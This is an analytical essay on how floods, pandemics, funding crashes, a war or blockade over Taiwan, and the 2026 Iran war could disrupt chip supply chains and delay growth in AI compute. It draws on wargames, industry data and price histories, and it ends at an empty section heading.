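Gwern first posted the essay in 2012 to ask whether anyone could slow Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The essay originally focused on brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, so slower chip progress would delay it. Gwern expected a smaller delay for AI written from scratch, which might need much less computing power.

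The argument depends on fabs being few and expensive. Fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one for 2015 at more than $26 billion. The cost per chip falls as a factory makes more chips and its staff gain experience, so many small fabs could not compete with a few huge ones, and the industry would stay concentrated even if that was dangerous. In 2013, fire struck a single SK Hynix plant in China that made almost a sixth of the world's supply of DRAM, the main memory chips in computers (Wang 2013, *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*).

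A chip can also be worthless if one of its hundreds of manufacturing steps goes wrong, so a brief power failure can ruin weeks of work. Gwern concluded that governments could slow computing by regulating or attacking fabs, though terrorists probably could not.

The essay's main evidence that such a setback can last comes from the hard-drive industry. Thailand assembled about 40% of the world's drives when floods reached its factories in October 2011. Western Digital, the largest maker, produced about 60% of its drives at a plant where the water rose to 1.8 metres. *The flood that caused a drought* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Talavera and Vu, 2023) traces the effects using monthly price listings from American online shops. The number of listings for Western Digital's drives fell by 44% within a month and by almost 60% by the fourth month. Price indexes rose by as much as 38%. Other makers' drives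 also became scarcer and more expensive as buyers turned to them, but the prices of processors and solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory, hardly changed.

Western Digital repaired its factory quickly. Divers brought up the submerged machines, and workers took them apart, cleaned them and reassembled them, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood* describes. The company saved about 80% of the damaged equipment at a total cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It made its first drive 46 days after the flood and returned to normal capacity a couple of months later.

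Prices took much longer to recover. The storage company Backblaze paid 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and as much as 6 cents after the floods, and did not pay 4 cents again until September 2013. In March 2011 Gwern had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. Assuming that storage prices halve every year, a version of Kryder's law, he calculated that such a drive should later have cost $25. It actually cost $100, which is four times as much, or two missed halvings, so he put the setback at two years. He then predicted that prices would start halving every year again from that higher level, but they did not.

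That prediction starts from the August 2012 price, when a dollar bought 20 gigabytes. The table compares it with a slower trend in which prices fall 26% a year, as Backblaze's costs did on average between January 2009 and January 2011, before the floods.

| Gigabytes per dollar | Gwern's prediction | Prices falling 26% a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 27.0 | 23.3 |
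| March 2014 | 53.6 | 32.1 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 36.4 | 33.0 |

The prediction therefore failed mostly because it assumed that prices would halve every year. DSHR's Blog (2016), which covers digital storage, puts the historical decline at 30% to 40% a year and finds that it began to slow in 2010, before the floods. Once the factories had recovered, prices fell almost as fast as Backblaze's had before the floods, but they started from a higher level and did not return to the earlier trend. In September 2013, Backblaze was paying nearly twice what it would have paid if that trend had continued.

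Mergers explain some of this gap. The number of drive makers fell from seven to three in about ten years, and the last two mergers, both agreed before the floods, closed in December 2011 and March 2012. Nakata, Sawada and Sekiguchi, in a chapter of ERIA's *Key Messages*, note that prices and profit margins stayed above their old levels while shipments settled slightly below their old level. They suggest that the floods may have triggered a de facto cartel, but say they would need more detailed data to show this. IEEE Spectrum reports that gross margins at the two largest makers rose from around 20% to around 30%. If costs had stayed the same, that would have raised prices by only 14%, so higher margins cannot explain most of the gap.

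Technical limits and a shrinking market probably explain more of the slowdown than the floods do. Engineers had made the magnetic spots on a disk so small that heat could erase them, and the technology meant to solve this was repeatedly delayed. Drive shipments peaked in 2010 and then fell by about 9% a year as flash memory replaced hard drives, according to StorageNewsletter. With sales falling, manufacturers had little reason to invest and had to spread fixed costs over fewer drives. The floods clearly caused the price spike of late 2011, but some of the two years that Gwern counted as lost would probably have been lost anyway.

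The chip cases are also evidence against the idea that small disturbances cause lasting setbacks, since companies repaired nearly all of the damage within weeks or months. But Gwern notes that Moore's law has continued through decades without a major war in Japan, Taiwan or the United States. The industry's record of quick recovery therefore comes from accidents that left almost everything around the damaged factory intact.

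### The pandemic and its chip shortage

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 came mostly from shifts in demand rather than damage to factories. In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled chip orders. Meanwhile, people stuck at home were buying laptops and games consoles, so fabs switched to making chips for those. When car sales recovered later that year, the fabs had no spare capacity. A winter storm then stopped several fabs in Texas in February 2021, and a fire in March damaged the Naka plant again, which took about three months to return to full output. Carmakers could not build millions of the cars they had planned.

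Yet the industry made more chips during the shortage than before it. Worldwide chip sales rose 26% in 2021 to a record $556 billion, and by 2023 many chipmakers had more stock than they could sell. The shortage mostly affected cheap chips made on older processes, which earned too little to justify new fabs. It did not stop the rapid growth in the compute used to train frontier models. Storage also kept getting cheaper. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell 56% between 2017 and November 2022, according to TechRadar's *HDD storage costs could continue to plummet*.

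Covid-19 was a fairly mild test of what a pandemic can do to chipmaking. Fabs are highly automated, governments let most of them stay open, and the disease killed few people of working age. A much deadlier disease could keep technicians away from work for months or kill many of them. Travel bans could also stop equipment makers from sending engineers to repair their machines. Data centres need fewer people, so installed chips might keep running after fabs slowed, until operators could no longer replace failed parts.

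A pandemic also changes what people buy. In 2020 that helped chipmakers, because work and entertainment moved online. A pandemic that did more damage to the economy would leave customers and investors with less money for computing, so it would affect AI much as a financial crash would.

### If the money stops

A financial crash leaves fabs, chips and data centres intact, but it can remove the money for more of them. AI companies and their suppliers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing because they expect revenue to keep growing fast. If investors stopped believing that, existing contracts would keep chips arriving for a while, since suppliers would try to hold customers to them. But the contracts could also spread losses. If a company could not pay, its chip supplier, the owners of its data centres and the banks that had lent to them would lose money.

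The chip industry has been through two large slumps this century. After the dot-com boom ended, worldwide chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, and did not pass their old peak until 2004. Sales fell less after the 2008 financial crisis. They were 11% below their 2007 level in 2009 and reached a new record in 2010. The ERIA chapter shows that hard-drive shipments dipped around 2001 but otherwise grew exponentially until 2010. Technical progress continued through both slumps, with Intel introducing a new manufacturing process about every two years from 2001 to 2009.

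AI compute is more exposed because its stock has been growing much faster. Suppose yearly production of AI compute followed the same path as chip sales after 2000. A stock of 100 units that had been doubling every year would reach about 250 units after three years instead of 800, a lag of 1.7 years. If production followed the milder path of chip sales after 2007, the stock would reach 310 units, a lag of 1.4 years. The two results are close because most of the lag comes from production no longer growing rather than from the fall in sales. Both estimates somewhat overstate the lag, since improving chips mean the same money buys more computing each year.

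A collapse in AI funding could also be deeper than either slump. Those sales figures cover the whole chip market, where orders from other customers partly offset a drop in orders from one kind of customer. AI chip sales depend on a few large buyers, several of which rely on outside investors. If they all cut back at once, production could fall by far more than a third, and the earlier example of an 80% cut for two years would be a fair comparison.

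Researchers would still have the installed chips, probably at lower prices, because creditors who took over a bankrupt company's data centre would want to keep it earning money. When telecom companies failed after 2001, their optical cables stayed in the ground and new owners used them for many years. AI chips wear out much sooner, so a slump as long as the one after 2000 would outlast many of the chips installed during the boom.

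The crash could also cause a shortage later. Fabs take years to build, and companies stop building when they doubt they can sell the chips. Intel halted work on its Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014 after about $1 billion of construction, although it eventually finished the fab. If TSMC, the memory makers and ASML all postponed their expansions, AI companies whose funding returned two years later would find too little capacity, much as carmakers did in 2020.

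### Why some disruptions last

Spare capacity did much to keep some disruptions short. In 1993, rival resin makers were able to increase production. The April 2024 earthquake had a negligible effect on memory supply because memory makers had ample stocks and demand was weak, according to AnandTech's *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2*. AI hardware now has very little slack because memory and leading-edge wafers are both in short supply. An accident that buyers would hardly have noticed in 2024 could reduce deliveries to AI companies today.

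Disruptions also do less damage when buyers can find substitutes. Chipmakers found other resins within a week, but computer makers had no good replacement for hard drives in 2011, when solid-state drives were still expensive. AI chip designers cannot quickly move a chip from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, because each manufacturer's process has its own design rules. Engineers would have to redo much of the design and test it again, which typically takes a year or more.

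High profits make it easier to pay for repairs. Gwern doubted in the early 2010s that chip manufacturers could survive losing one or two fabs, since a fab cost a large part of a year's revenue. TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was about $25 billion, roughly the price of the fab it had once planned for 2015, and its gross margin was close to 60%. Its customers would also pay heavily to get their chips sooner. But high margins do not guarantee that output will grow quickly again. The drive makers earned more after the floods while shipping fewer drives, and a company as dominant as TSMC might not rush to lower prices either.

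Every quick recovery also relied on people who knew the machines. Western Digital still had its own workers, and Renesas could call on thousands of outsiders because the rest of Japanese industry was mostly intact. Replacing such people would take longer than replacing equipment. A leading-edge process depends heavily on practical experience of how particular machines behave, and most of the engineers with that experience of TSMC's newest processes live near its fabs in Taiwan.

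## A war or blockade over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could cut TSMC's fabs off from fuel, spare parts and foreign engineers. China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The setback to AI would depend on whether the fabs survived and whether anyone could still supply and staff them.

### A quarantine or blockade

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would board and inspect ships bound for Taiwan and call it law enforcement. A blockade is an act of war, but either could stop ships from reaching Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 wargames on the subject run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the scenario, commercial shipping to Taiwan stops after China seizes several vessels, because shipping companies will not take the risk.

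Natural gas would run out first. It generates about half of Taiwan's electricity and is hard to store. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts Taiwan's reserves at 12 days of gas, 40 days of coal and 140 days of crude oil. In March 2026 the economics minister put the gas reserve at more than 11 days, with about 30 shipments arriving each month, according to the Taipei Times. China would therefore need to stop only about one tanker a day to cut off the supply. Taiwan plans to raise the gas reserve to 14 days from 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026).

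Taiwan's electricity demand in July has been up to 40% higher than in February, according to the Atlantic Council. If gas use rose as much, a reserve that lasts 11 days in winter would last about eight in summer. In July 2026, Chinese coast guard ships rehearsed a blockade east of the island. Taiwan's government responded with a wargame and live drills for an energy crisis, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026).

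The fabs could probably keep running for some weeks after the gas ran out. TSMC uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity, so with half the supply gone it would need just under a fifth of the rest. In *Silicon's Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026), Oxford Economics expects the authorities to protect chipmaking at first and cut power to households and less valuable factories.

That would become impossible once the coal ran out. If nothing got through the blockade, electricity would fall to 20% of normal in week nine, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). TSMC alone would need almost half of that, and CSIS thinks 20% would cover only emergency services. All manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). The large oil stock would hardly help, because Taiwan generates little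 electricity from oil. Bigger fuel stocks and other preparations would help much more, leaving Taiwan with 80% of its electricity in week eight.

In July 2026, Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, said on a podcast that a fab shut down by a blackout could not resume work for 90 days, and that the damage to the world economy would exceed that of the Great Depression. Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the warning, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The ministry said that nearly all Taiwanese chip companies had stayed in operation after the earthquakes of 1999 and 2024, that the country had diversified its sources of oil and gas, and that it had more than 10% of its generating capacity to spare on 342 days of 2025.

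Most of this does not answer Gelsinger's argument. New gas suppliers would not help if their tankers could not reach Taiwan, and spare power stations would still need fuel. The earthquakes give some reason to doubt the 90-day figure. In 1999, TSMC's output was back to 90% of normal three days after full power returned. A blackout lasting months would be harder to recover from, since the cleanrooms would lose their filtered air and engineers would have to recalibrate the machines. But TSMC would have weeks of warning and could shut down in an orderly way, which should ruin fewer wafers than an earthquake.

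If the fabs stop in week nine and power returns in week 20, TSMC loses about three months of output, provided the fabs restart as fast as in 1999 and the half-finished wafers survive. It loses about nine months if restarting takes 90 days and every wafer has to be started over, which takes another three months or more. Compute would fall behind by roughly as much, but could partly catch up later because the fabs would still exist. Deliveries of finished chips would end sooner than if only the fabs had closed, because most of TSMC's packaging lines are in Taiwan too. Customers would receive only the chips that had already left those lines, about eight weeks' worth.

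Fabs also use up photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern, as well as specialty gases, blank wafers and machine parts. Much of this comes from Japan, the United States and Europe. Cancian found that an airlift could replace only a small percentage of Taiwan's normal deliveries, but this is a bigger problem for fuel than for chipmaking supplies, which are light. Finished chips are light too. Even at a kilogram for each H100-equivalent, the 4 million sold per quarter in late 2025 would have weighed 4,000 tonnes, or about 40 loads for a large cargo plane. Flights could continue only while China left the airspace open and insurers accepted the risk. Foreign engineers might leave before any of these supplies ran short.

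The length of a blockade would depend heavily on the United States. In the wargames, Chinese submarines and mines sank 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan when it fought alone, even with American munitions. In one game with American escorts, electricity fell as low as 35% of normal and recovered fully by week 20, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. The government could conceivably have kept the fabs running throughout. But two of the five games in which players could escalate freely ended in a general war. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* points out that China might also bomb the fuel stocks. The reserves would then last fewer days than officially stated.

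China might instead use a quarantine to gain control of TSMC. In one scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Chinese investors offer to buy 51% of the company. Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the sale is complete. The fabs might then keep running with little interruption, but American AI companies could still lose their supply if China refused to sell to them or the US government barred them from buying.

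### An invasion that leaves the fabs standing

An invasion would probably halt production within days or weeks, even if nobody damaged a fab. Ports and airports would close, many engineers would be unable or unwilling to go to work, and fuel would run short as in a blockade.

Even if China won, it would have trouble using the fabs. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason point out that production would require willing engineers from both TSMC and ASML, and an uninterrupted supply of imported materials. Without close attention, ASML's machines might not work properly for even a day. Kumar (2026) reports in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that ASML can also switch off its EUV machines remotely, and that the Dutch government has tested this in simulated invasions.

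Taiwan could disable the fabs itself. Yadav and Reason think a threat to blow them up would not deter China, because China wants Taiwan for political reasons, and that the threat might demoralise the Taiwanese. They find sabotage more credible. One target would be the photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, because a flaw in a mask spoils the chips printed with it. Such sabotage would also be easier to undo than demolition if Taiwan later regained control.

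Some production could resume under occupation. Older lines that do not need EUV machines would be the easiest to restart, but they cannot make leading-edge AI chips. Yadav and Reason doubt that other countries would keep up sanctions for long, so some foreign suppliers might eventually return. Even then, American AI companies could hardly count on supplies from TSMC under Beijing's control. For them, the first few years would be much the same whether China captured or destroyed the fabs.

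Losing TSMC's engineers could matter more than losing its buildings. Kumar writes that the United States has considered plans to evacuate the engineers. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely, because it would succeed only if the organisers correctly identified the irreplaceable people and those people were willing to return if needed. But even a few hundred experienced engineers could greatly speed up the work at TSMC's fabs abroad.

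### A war that destroys the fabs

An invasion would not necessarily destroy the leading-edge fabs, though *If Taiwan Falls, the Fabs Burn*, a paper posted on a chip industry forum, calls their destruction "a structural certainty". Both sides would have reasons to spare them, and the earthquakes showed that fabs can withstand considerable shaking. But an attacker could cripple a fab without hitting it, by hitting the plants that supply its power, water and gases. Hsinchu's science park is also only a few miles from an air base. Some Americans want to destroy the fabs deliberately, and Kumar reports that a US Army journal has advocated bombing them if China invades.

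The chips already in American data centres would keep working. South Korea's memory factories would also keep working if the war did not spread there, but they would have few processors to supply. Micron would lose output because it makes much of its memory in Taiwan.

Replacing the machines alone would take years. TSMC owns half of ASML's machines, according to Yadav and Reason. ASML had shipped roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025 and was recently shipping about 50 a year. If half of them were in Taiwan, ASML would need three years at that rate to replace them, or about two if its planned expansion succeeded, and it would have to turn away every other customer. New fabs would take longer, since TSMC started building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production only at the end of 2024, in peacetime and with help from Taiwan.

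### Replacing TSMC

TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan are the nearest substitute for those on the island. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* reports that the overseas fabs are now operating in high volume, although Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, once predicted that America's effort to bring chipmaking home would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". TSMC plans to open its next Arizona fab earlier than it first intended and to make more advanced chips in Japan, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025). Goldstein's *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) reports that the company intends to spend about $250 billion on ten American plants in all.

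TSMC's first Arizona fab alone could supply dies for about 3 million H100-equivalents a quarter if it made nothing else. It was designed for about 20,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 4-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Each Blackwell processor contains two dies of about 8 square centimetres, and roughly 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If three-quarters of the dies are usable, one wafer gives about 22 processors, equivalent to about 50 H100s. The industry sold 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter in late 2025, and would be selling about 10 million a quarter by late 2026 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

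This is an upper limit, since Apple and other customers also use the fab. Packaging would be the tighter constraint. Nvidia's first Blackwell wafer from Arizona, in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028. Servers also depend on Taiwanese companies, including five for AMD's Helios system, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. The Council also doubts that the American fabs will expand in time to affect the AI race with China, because they face shortages of labour and water.

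Samsung and Intel could also make AI chips, but large deliveries would probably be about two years away. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* notes that processors from one manufacturer cannot directly replace those from another. A company like Nvidia would first have to buy capacity, which Samsung might already have promised to other customers. It would then have to spend a year or more redesigning its chips, order new masks, and wait months for the first wafers.

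Some of that work may already be under way. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm are urgently looking for second suppliers and prefer Samsung to Intel, according to a Deutsche Bank note relayed in a forum post by jiakun0618, *TSMC faces a capacity shortage, leading six major foundries to choose Samsung*. Production of a chip that Samsung was already making when war began could expand much faster than production of one that still needed redesigning. But the more of Samsung's capacity these companies book in peacetime, the less would be left to replace TSMC's output in a war.

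New manufacturers also tend to have lower yields, the share of dies that work. A simple model puts the yield at e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of 1-square-centimetre phone chips would work, but only 45% of 8-square-centimetre AI dies. If the defect rate doubled, the yields would fall to 82% and 20%. Designers recover some losses by switching off the faulty parts of a die. Still, most AI dies could be unusable on a process good enough for phone chips. Samsung reportedly struggled with yields when it introduced its 3-nanometre process.

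Yields improve as engineers trace each defect to a particular machine or step. TSMC's best engineers for this work are in Taiwan, and its Arizona operation has relied on staff sent from there. Samsung and Intel have their own engineers, so they depend less on Taiwan for this expertise, but they also buy some materials and parts from Taiwanese suppliers, which could take years to replace.

### Why the estimates of delay differ

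Published estimates of the setback range from under two years to 15 years, but they measure different things. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* contrasts a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC with a 2022 forecast that world microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Other forecasters estimate that advanced AI would be delayed by a few years.

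| Estimate | What would take that long | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Rival manufacturers catching up with TSMC | Rivals keep their engineers and suppliers |
| A few years | Advanced AI arriving after chip designs move to Samsung and new fabs open | Other countries' fabs keep working but have little spare capacity |
| Perhaps 15 years | World chip production recovering from early-2000s levels | Taiwan's engineers and suppliers are lost, and fabs elsewhere cannot manage without them |

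A rival could plausibly make a comparable chip in twenty months, but replacing TSMC's volume would take much longer because fabs and EUV machines are slow to build. It is unclear from the post which of these the twenty-month figure refers to.

Critics of the estimate of a few years object that Samsung is only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel about two, and that Nvidia was using Samsung's fabs not long ago. This shows that AI companies could eventually do without TSMC, which both sides accept, but it is weaker evidence of how soon they could. Nvidia used Samsung mainly for its 2020 graphics cards, while TSMC made its main AI chip of that year. The estimate also allows for a case in which AI companies already use most of Samsung's capacity when the war starts and so gain little by turning to it. That case is closer to reality in 2026 than it was a few years ago. But AI companies can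 now outbid phone makers for the remaining capacity, which would once have been difficult.

The 15-year forecast is now the most out of date. It appeared before TSMC had a leading-edge fab operating outside Taiwan. It also relied on the claim that TSMC makes over half of the world's chips, but Yadav and Reason give that as its share of made-to-order chips, which leaves out most memory and Intel's own processors. Taiwan has about a fifth of the world's chipmaking capacity measured in wafers. Losing that capacity would not take world production back to the early 2000s unless a lack of Taiwanese materials also closed fabs elsewhere. The forecast still has a point about the workforce, because a country can pay for a new fab within a few years but cannot train workers with decades of experience in that time.

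### How far compute would fall behind

Suppose a war destroyed TSMC's Taiwanese fabs at the end of 2026. If sales had kept growing as before, the industry would by then have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents and would be selling about 40 million a year. Huawei's separate supply chain made roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. If fabs in other countries added a few per cent more, world production in 2027 would be about 10% of its prewar rate.

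Production might reach 30% in 2028 if Arizona's first fab made only AI chips and packaging lines outside Taiwan could handle them. It might reach 60% in 2029, with a second Arizona fab and redesigned chips made by Samsung and Intel. These percentages are guesses, but they fit the capacity and lead times above.

Factories would then add 40 million H100-equivalents over three years, bringing the total sold to 90 million. Without the war, the total would have grown 2.5-fold a year and reached 90 million in about eight months, so compute would be 2.4 years behind at the end of 2029. The lag would rise towards three years if production then returned to its old rate and grew 2.5-fold a year again.

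The length of the disruption matters far more than the speed of recovery. If production reached 30%, 60% and 100% of its old rate in three successive years, compute would be 2.0 years behind. If it stayed at 10% for all three years, compute would be 2.8 years behind. Five years at 10% would put compute 4.6 years behind. As with a funding slump, most of the lag comes from lost growth.

The delay to advanced AI would probably be shorter. If methods kept improving threefold a year regardless of chip supply, AI progress would be about 13 months behind at the end of 2029, rather than 2.4 years. If the installed chips were already enough for advanced AI, the war might hardly delay it. Chip failures would lengthen the delay, but only slightly at first. If chips last five years, only those sold by the end of 2024 would be gone by the end of 2029, which is fewer than 7 million of the 50 million.

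The path without a war in this comparison is also optimistic. On that path, the industry sells over 700 million H100-equivalents between 2027 and 2029, despite the shortages of memory, wafers and lithography machines. If growth was going to slow anyway, the war would reduce compute by less than these figures suggest, though the delay would not necessarily be shorter.

### Who would lead afterwards

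The United States would start with far more installed chips than China. Customs records since 2022 imply that the United States holds 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%. At those shares, the United States would have about 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 5 million. Most of China's chip production would probably survive if fighting stayed away from the mainland, but it is small. At 6% of the world total, Huawei's output would be about 2.4 million H100-equivalents a year.

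At that rate China would need about 13 years to match the American stock, even if the United States received no new chips. If Huawei's output doubled every year, China would need about four. The United States would probably receive some new chips in that time, since Arizona's first fab could in principle supply dies for five times Huawei's yearly output. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would also lose access to Nvidia's chips, because the United States would almost certainly stop selling them and crack down on smuggling.

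Industry experts cited by TrendForce are more pessimistic. They think that if the United States lost TSMC and had to rely on Intel alone, China could eventually overtake it. Relying on Intel alone was a more natural assumption before TSMC's Arizona fab opened. The longer-term worry remains, though, because China's surviving fabs could keep expanding while the United States replaced what it had lost in Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Such a ban would be costly in peacetime but would leave those companies with less to lose in a war.

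China's main difficulty would be making more and better chips. Lawfare says the country has so far expanded domestic chip production with mixed success. China would also need imported parts for many of its machines. Even so, Chinese developers are only a few months behind their American rivals, despite having much less compute. A seven-to-one American lead in chips might therefore not mean a long lead in AI, especially if the war pushed both countries to rely on better methods.

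A peace settlement could shift the balance again by leaving China with better chips than it had before the conflict. If the fabs survived, China might demand access to TSMC's production or ASML's machines in return for ending a blockade, and an American government that cared little about advanced AI might agree. Compute would then recover sooner for everyone.

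## War that cuts off energy, materials and money

A war far from any chip factory can still deprive the AI industry of fuel, materials or investment. The 2026 war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran is the best test of this so far. Persian Gulf countries export large amounts of natural gas and helium, and their governments are among the biggest investors in AI.

### The war and the Strait of Hormuz

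The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Shipping through the strait almost stopped, which blocked about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) supply and about a third of its helium. Iran also struck oil and gas plants in neighbouring states, along with data centres belonging to Oracle and Amazon.

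Several attempts to reopen the strait failed. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues (2026) report that Iran immediately closed the strait again in response to Israeli attacks in Lebanon. Later that month, Iran let some ships through and then stopped them again because of an American blockade of its ports, according to PBS. A memorandum in June lifted both blockades. In early July, Iran attacked commercial ships and the ceasefire collapsed. The war was still going on in December.

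The number of ships crossing the Strait of Hormuz is a poor guide to how much oil gets out. In early December, crossings by ships with their transponders on were 6% of the pre-war level of about 138 a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). But many tankers sail with their transponders off (Tan, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*, 2026). Estimates for mid-October put the flow of oil through the strait at about 82% of its pre-war level.

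Helium supplies did not recover in the same way. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of the world's supply was still cut off. Producers extract helium while processing natural gas, and Iranian strikes had damaged Qatar's infrastructure and disrupted its access to the sea.

### Why chipmakers could afford the energy

Epoch AI published its analysis of the war on 10 April, when the strait had been closed for about six weeks. Epoch AI expected little harm to the most important parts of the supply chain, even if the closure lasted many more months.

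| Part of the supply chain | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Asia | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | High | Medium to high |

The low rating for fabs rests on TSMC's small electricity bill, which Epoch AI puts at under 3% of revenue. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, which cost about $3 billion at the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour. That is closer to 3.3% of its revenue of about NT$2.9 trillion, but the difference hardly affects the argument. With an operating margin above 50%, TSMC could have paid about 16 times as much for electricity before making a loss.

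Actual price rises were far smaller. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70% by April. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies estimated that a year-long closure could take European gas to $40 per million British thermal units, almost four times its pre-war price. If TSMC's electricity bill also quadrupled, the extra cost would be about 10% of its 2024 revenue.

TSMC's customers could also absorb part of the increase. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%, so it pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, about $10,000. If TSMC's margin is 50%, the chip costs about $5,000 to make, or an eighth of the final price, and electricity is only a small part of that $5,000.

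In a severe shortage, though, the Taiwanese government would decide who got electricity, and might not favor the highest bidder. It already keeps household electricity cheap relative to industrial electricity, and could cut off companies to protect homes. Epoch AI expects fabs to be the last industrial customers to lose power. It also thinks the United States might secure gas for Taiwan if chip production were in danger, and notes that Taiwan had received assurances from a "major" LNG producer. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the government had secured enough LNG by April to last at least through May.

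American data centres were protected in a different way. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at full capacity before the war. Buyers in Europe and Asia could not import more American gas at any price, so American prices stayed stable. Most AI chips are in the United States, so this protected a large part of the compute stock.

Planned data centres in Europe and Asia were more exposed. Epoch AI thought there might be cancellations, particularly among the smaller cloud companies, some of which have weak finances. It was less sure that cancellations would reduce the world's compute. Nvidia could cut its prices to rescue some projects, and others could move to the United States if sites with grid connections were available there.

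### Helium

Fabs use helium to cool wafers and keep other gases away from them. Helium is hard to replace. Neon could do some of the same work, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers for the helium that remained. It cited an estimate that the chip industry uses 24% of the world's supply. If a third of the supply disappeared and chipmakers kept buying as much as before, everyone else would have about 44% less. That would hurt laboratories and hospitals, which use helium in MRI scanners, but leave enough for every fab. Epoch AI was cautious about its prediction because the author did not know much about helium, and it noted that the logistics might be difficult.

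Taiwan was the most exposed of the major buyers. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). TSMC said in April that it had safety stocks and suppliers in several regions and expected no near-term effect on its operations. South Korea reported having enough helium to last through June.

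*US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by mid-July the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for all three. Stocks had lasted long enough for Asian buyers to switch suppliers. A chemist Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any company closing a plant for lack of helium, but Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers was restricting deliveries.

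Meanwhile, governments were making the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April to protect its own users, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, takes the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect Middle Eastern supplies to recover soon. The United States had no public reserve to release because it had finished selling its helium stockpile in 2024. In October it added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal money available to producers, according to St. John (2026) in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

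### The neon shortage of 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already caused a similar scare over neon. The lasers that print most layers of a chip run on a gas mixture that is mainly neon. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half the world's chip-grade neon, and both had stopped work by mid-March 2022. Neon prices rose several-fold, but no major chipmaker is known to have halted production because of it.

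Outbidding other users can explain less of that outcome, because chipmakers are the main buyers of highly purified neon. They relied on stocks, used less gas in each laser and found new suppliers. Neon prices had already jumped once, after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which gave chipmakers a reason to prepare. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting about 40% of its neon from South Korean producers.

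New neon supplies were also fairly easy to develop. Large steelworks already separate air to get oxygen, and with extra equipment they can collect the neon in it too. Helium comes mainly from a limited number of gas fields, and producers can't open a new one quickly, so in the helium shortage chipmakers had to take a larger share of the existing supply. Both episodes ended well for chipmakers, but neither solution would work for a material that only chipmakers use and only one country can produce.

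### Chip output during the closure

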